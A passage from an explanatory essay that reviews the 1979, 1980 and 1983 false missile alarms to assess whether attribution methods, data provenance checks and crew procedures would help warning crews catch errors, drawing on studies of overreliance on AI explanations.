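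Suppose a fusion model had run on NORAD's computers, and the test scenario had supplied it with simulated infrared detections and simulated radar tracks, each as strong as in case A of the toy model. An attribution method would have correctly shown that both inputs supported the "attack" verdict and that either was sufficient alone, although neither sensor had detected a missile. Separate radar and infrared chains would also have returned "attack" if they had received the same test data. A well-made simulation would have passed a check that the launch points matched the radar tracks.

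The real sensors reported no missiles, which was very strong evidence against the attack shown on the display. If a radar detected only one missile in ten, and each miss was independent of the others, it would miss every missile in a 200-missile attack less than one time in a billion. With only two missiles, it would miss both 81 percent of the time. But a radar that is down misses everything, so a lack of detections is evidence only if the crew knows that the radar is working and covers the right part of the sky.

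### June 1980: an error after the analysis

The false alarm of 3 June, seven months later, came from a fault in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD continuously transmitted messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the times for the alarm.

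| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts had received different numbers. But it took 32 minutes to close the incident formally, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference partly to make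 sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling it led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again. This time NORAD assessed "no confidence" in the displays soon after the first conference began, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

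A fusion model at NORAD would have returned "no attack" on both days, because the false numbers appeared only after the analysis, so an attribution method would have had no attack verdict to explain. SAC could have noticed that the model's verdict conflicted with the 200 missiles on SAC's display, but only if the verdict had reached SAC by another route. The faulty chip could also have altered attribution figures. If NORAD had sent a radar share of "00 percent" through the same equipment, SAC might have received "20 percent".

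### September 1983: a sensor that was fooled

On 26 September 1983, Soviet infrared satellites falsely reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had not expected the United States to start a war with five missiles and did not fully trust the new satellites. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Most of what is publicly known about the event comes from Petrov's own account, and there is no published official review like the American ones.

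An accurate attribution would have credited the whole verdict to infrared. That would have shown Petrov that he had no second confirmation, but it would not have helped him distinguish reflected sunlight from a launch. A real attack would have had the same attribution at that stage, because the missiles would not yet have risen into view of the Soviet radars.

Radar could confirm or refute the report only later, when missiles from the reported launch sites should have come into view. Petrov had to judge the report before then, and he relied on what he knew about the satellites and about how a nuclear war might start, two things that attribution does not cover.

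| False alarm | Infrared satellites | Radars | What an accurate attribution would have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Working, detected no launches | Working, detected no missiles | Both inputs supported the attack, if the test data filled both |
| June 1980 | Detected no launches | Detected no missiles | No attack verdict to explain |
| September 1983 | Reported five launches | Missiles would not have been in view | Infrared alone supported the attack |

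### Detections that were real but harmless

A second radar is a weak check on the first because both can track the same harmless object. Odom reports that when a falling rocket body was tracked in October 1979, the duty officer decided not to raise the alarm further partly because no second radar confirmed the track. But a second radar could have tracked the rocket body too. A few weeks earlier, the large radar in North Dakota had given a "high confidence" report of another object falling from orbit, and its track was accurate. An infrared satellite would have been a better check, because a rocket body falling from orbit has no burning engine and no new launch for the satellite to detect.

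Two different sensors can both detect a launch without showing what it is for. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one of them might have landed in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew where the missiles would land. If a satellite had detected the launch and a radar had tracked the missile, an attribution method would rightly have credited both, but the crew needed a better estimate of where the missile was going.

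### Tracing data back to the sensor

Attribution links a verdict to the model's inputs. To link those inputs to the sensors, a crew also needs to know the data's provenance (where the data came from and what has happened to them since).

After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD's engineers worked mainly on provenance. Hart and Goldwater and GAO describe these changes:

- New software traced each outgoing message through every stage of its preparation and compared the result with the original data.
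- A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving, which they had previously been unable to see.
- Line tests no longer used the format of an attack report.
- SAC's duty officers, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender calculates from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message changed on the way. This check could catch a chip that wrote 2s into a finished message, but it would not have caught the test data of 1979, because the computers would have calculated a valid number for the false message.

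To protect against that, each sensor site could add a digital signature to its reports, a number calculated from the report and a secret key that only the site holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A test scenario that entered NORAD's computers would then have no valid signature, unless someone had given the test software the sites' keys. The sites would also have to send signed, timestamped reports every few seconds when they detected nothing. A crew facing 200 simulated missiles would then see current, signed reports from the real sensors showing no missiles.

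A signature proves where a report came from, but not that it is right. The satellite that mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches in 1983 would have signed its false report. A radar site would also sign a test scenario that entered its computers before the signing stage.

Direct data lines are an older way of getting the same protection, but in 1980 they did not connect every sensor to every command post. The infrared satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data to all four posts, but the northern radars that would detect intercontinental missiles sent theirs only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles attributed to those northern radars, its staff could check the satellites directly but had to ask NORAD about the radar. To confirm an attack independently of the processing centre, a command post would need direct lines from both kinds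 of sensor.

### A check in order

The table shows a check that a crew could carry out during an alert. The times are rough estimates. The model times assume each run takes two to five seconds, the speed the Pentagon wants from its fusion software.

| Step | Question | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check sensor status and coverage | Was each sensor working, and should it have seen the missile by now? | 5 to 10 seconds |
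| 2. Read each single-sensor verdict | Does each sensor's data support an attack assessment? | 5 to 10 seconds |
| 3. Check signatures and direct data lines | Did the data come from the sensors? | Under 1 second for software, up to 60 for a person |
| 4. Run the fused model on both sensors, each alone and neither | Does the fused verdict need both sensors, or is one enough? | 2 to 5 seconds in parallel, 8 to 20 in sequence |
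| 5. Compare the result with past cases at the same stage of flight | Is the model relying on its sensors in an unusual way? | Up to 10 seconds |
| 6. Speak to the sensor sites | Do the people there see the same thing? | 1 to 5 minutes |

One person could finish the first five steps in under two minutes. The calls take longest, so another crew member should start them at the first alert. The estimate for calls comes from November 1979, when, by different accounts, the whole assessment took three to eight minutes. After June 1980, the command posts kept special voice circuits open to identify false displays quickly, which should shorten the calls. Calls can also fail, and under the 2011 instruction for regional warning, the warning centre should expect no response from some users during real events.

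The first check is sensor status, because a radar that detects nothing contradicts the infrared report only if the radar was working and should have detected the missile. The status board must also be current. In the regional warning system, stations must report an outage immediately only if it has lasted, or will probably last, more than two minutes. A two-minute delay is far too long for this check, and an automatic status signal every few seconds would be better.

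Only steps 4 and 5 use attribution. A crew short of time should skip them first, because the separate verdicts already show whether each sensor confirms the attack. The four runs are most useful when the fused model indicates an attack and a single-sensor verdict does not.

The time needed also depends on the number of missiles. Testing 200 tracks separately would take 800 runs, or 27 to 67 minutes if done one after another. Engineers would have to provide enough computers to do the runs in parallel, or test the evidence for the whole attack at once.

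For an intercontinental missile on the northern route, a crew would go through the steps twice. The infrared alert arrives three to four minutes after launch, and the first check could end by minute six. That check could establish that the satellite data were genuine and the radar was working, but the crew would still have only one confirmation. The second check would start at about minute 15, when the radar should have the missile in view, and could end by minute 20, including the calls. That would leave less than ten minutes for a decision. If a missile were launched from a submarine near the coast and only four or five minutes were left, the crew could finish the first five steps but might not reach the sites.

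Other methods in this field are too slow or belong in testing before the system enters service:

- A generated counterfactual input takes about a minute. A crew could wait for one, but not for hundreds.
- Testing for rare errors by slightly altering a radar track 3,000 times would take 100 minutes at two seconds a run, unless many computers shared the work.
- Removing interactions by pairing 1,000 cases with one another takes a million runs, or 23 days at that speed.
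- Training 25 versions of a model to see whether they rely on different sensors would take longer than any missile flight.

A language model could answer a question about its sensors within seconds, but a crew would still have to check the answer against steps 2 and 4.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people notice when it reveals a problem. No public experiment has tested whether missile warning crews notice, but several have tested doctors and members of the public.

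Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

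| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard AI predictions | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI predictions with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased AI predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased AI predictions with heat maps | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 percent without AI. The heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, but they recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to biased predictions, an improvement that was not statistically significant. If warning officers reacted the same way, they might still accept a fused verdict when a display showed that it relied on the wrong sensor.

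Explanations can also make people more confident, as language models' explanations of their own answers did. A chart giving radar and infrared 50 percent each could have this effect on a warning crew, because it looks like confirmation even in case B and with the 1979 test data.

People accept fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when they have to think before seeing them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found this in an experiment with 199 participants, which compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A warning display could apply the idea by showing the sensor status and separate verdicts first, and the fused score only after an officer had recorded a judgement, which would take a few seconds.

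Time pressure may change which kind of help works. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance. A time limit changed how they used the assistance and which kinds were most useful. People who tended to accept wrong AI answers also used the assistance differently from those who did not. Designers would therefore have to test a warning display with real crews, at the speed of a real alert.

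Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the mazes were hard and an explanation made checking much less work, but explanations made no difference when the mazes were easy.

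According to the Department of Defense report, sensor indications in June 1980 appeared on the same boards as the computer's results, so duty officers could see from the beginning that no sensor had detected any of the hundreds of missiles displayed.
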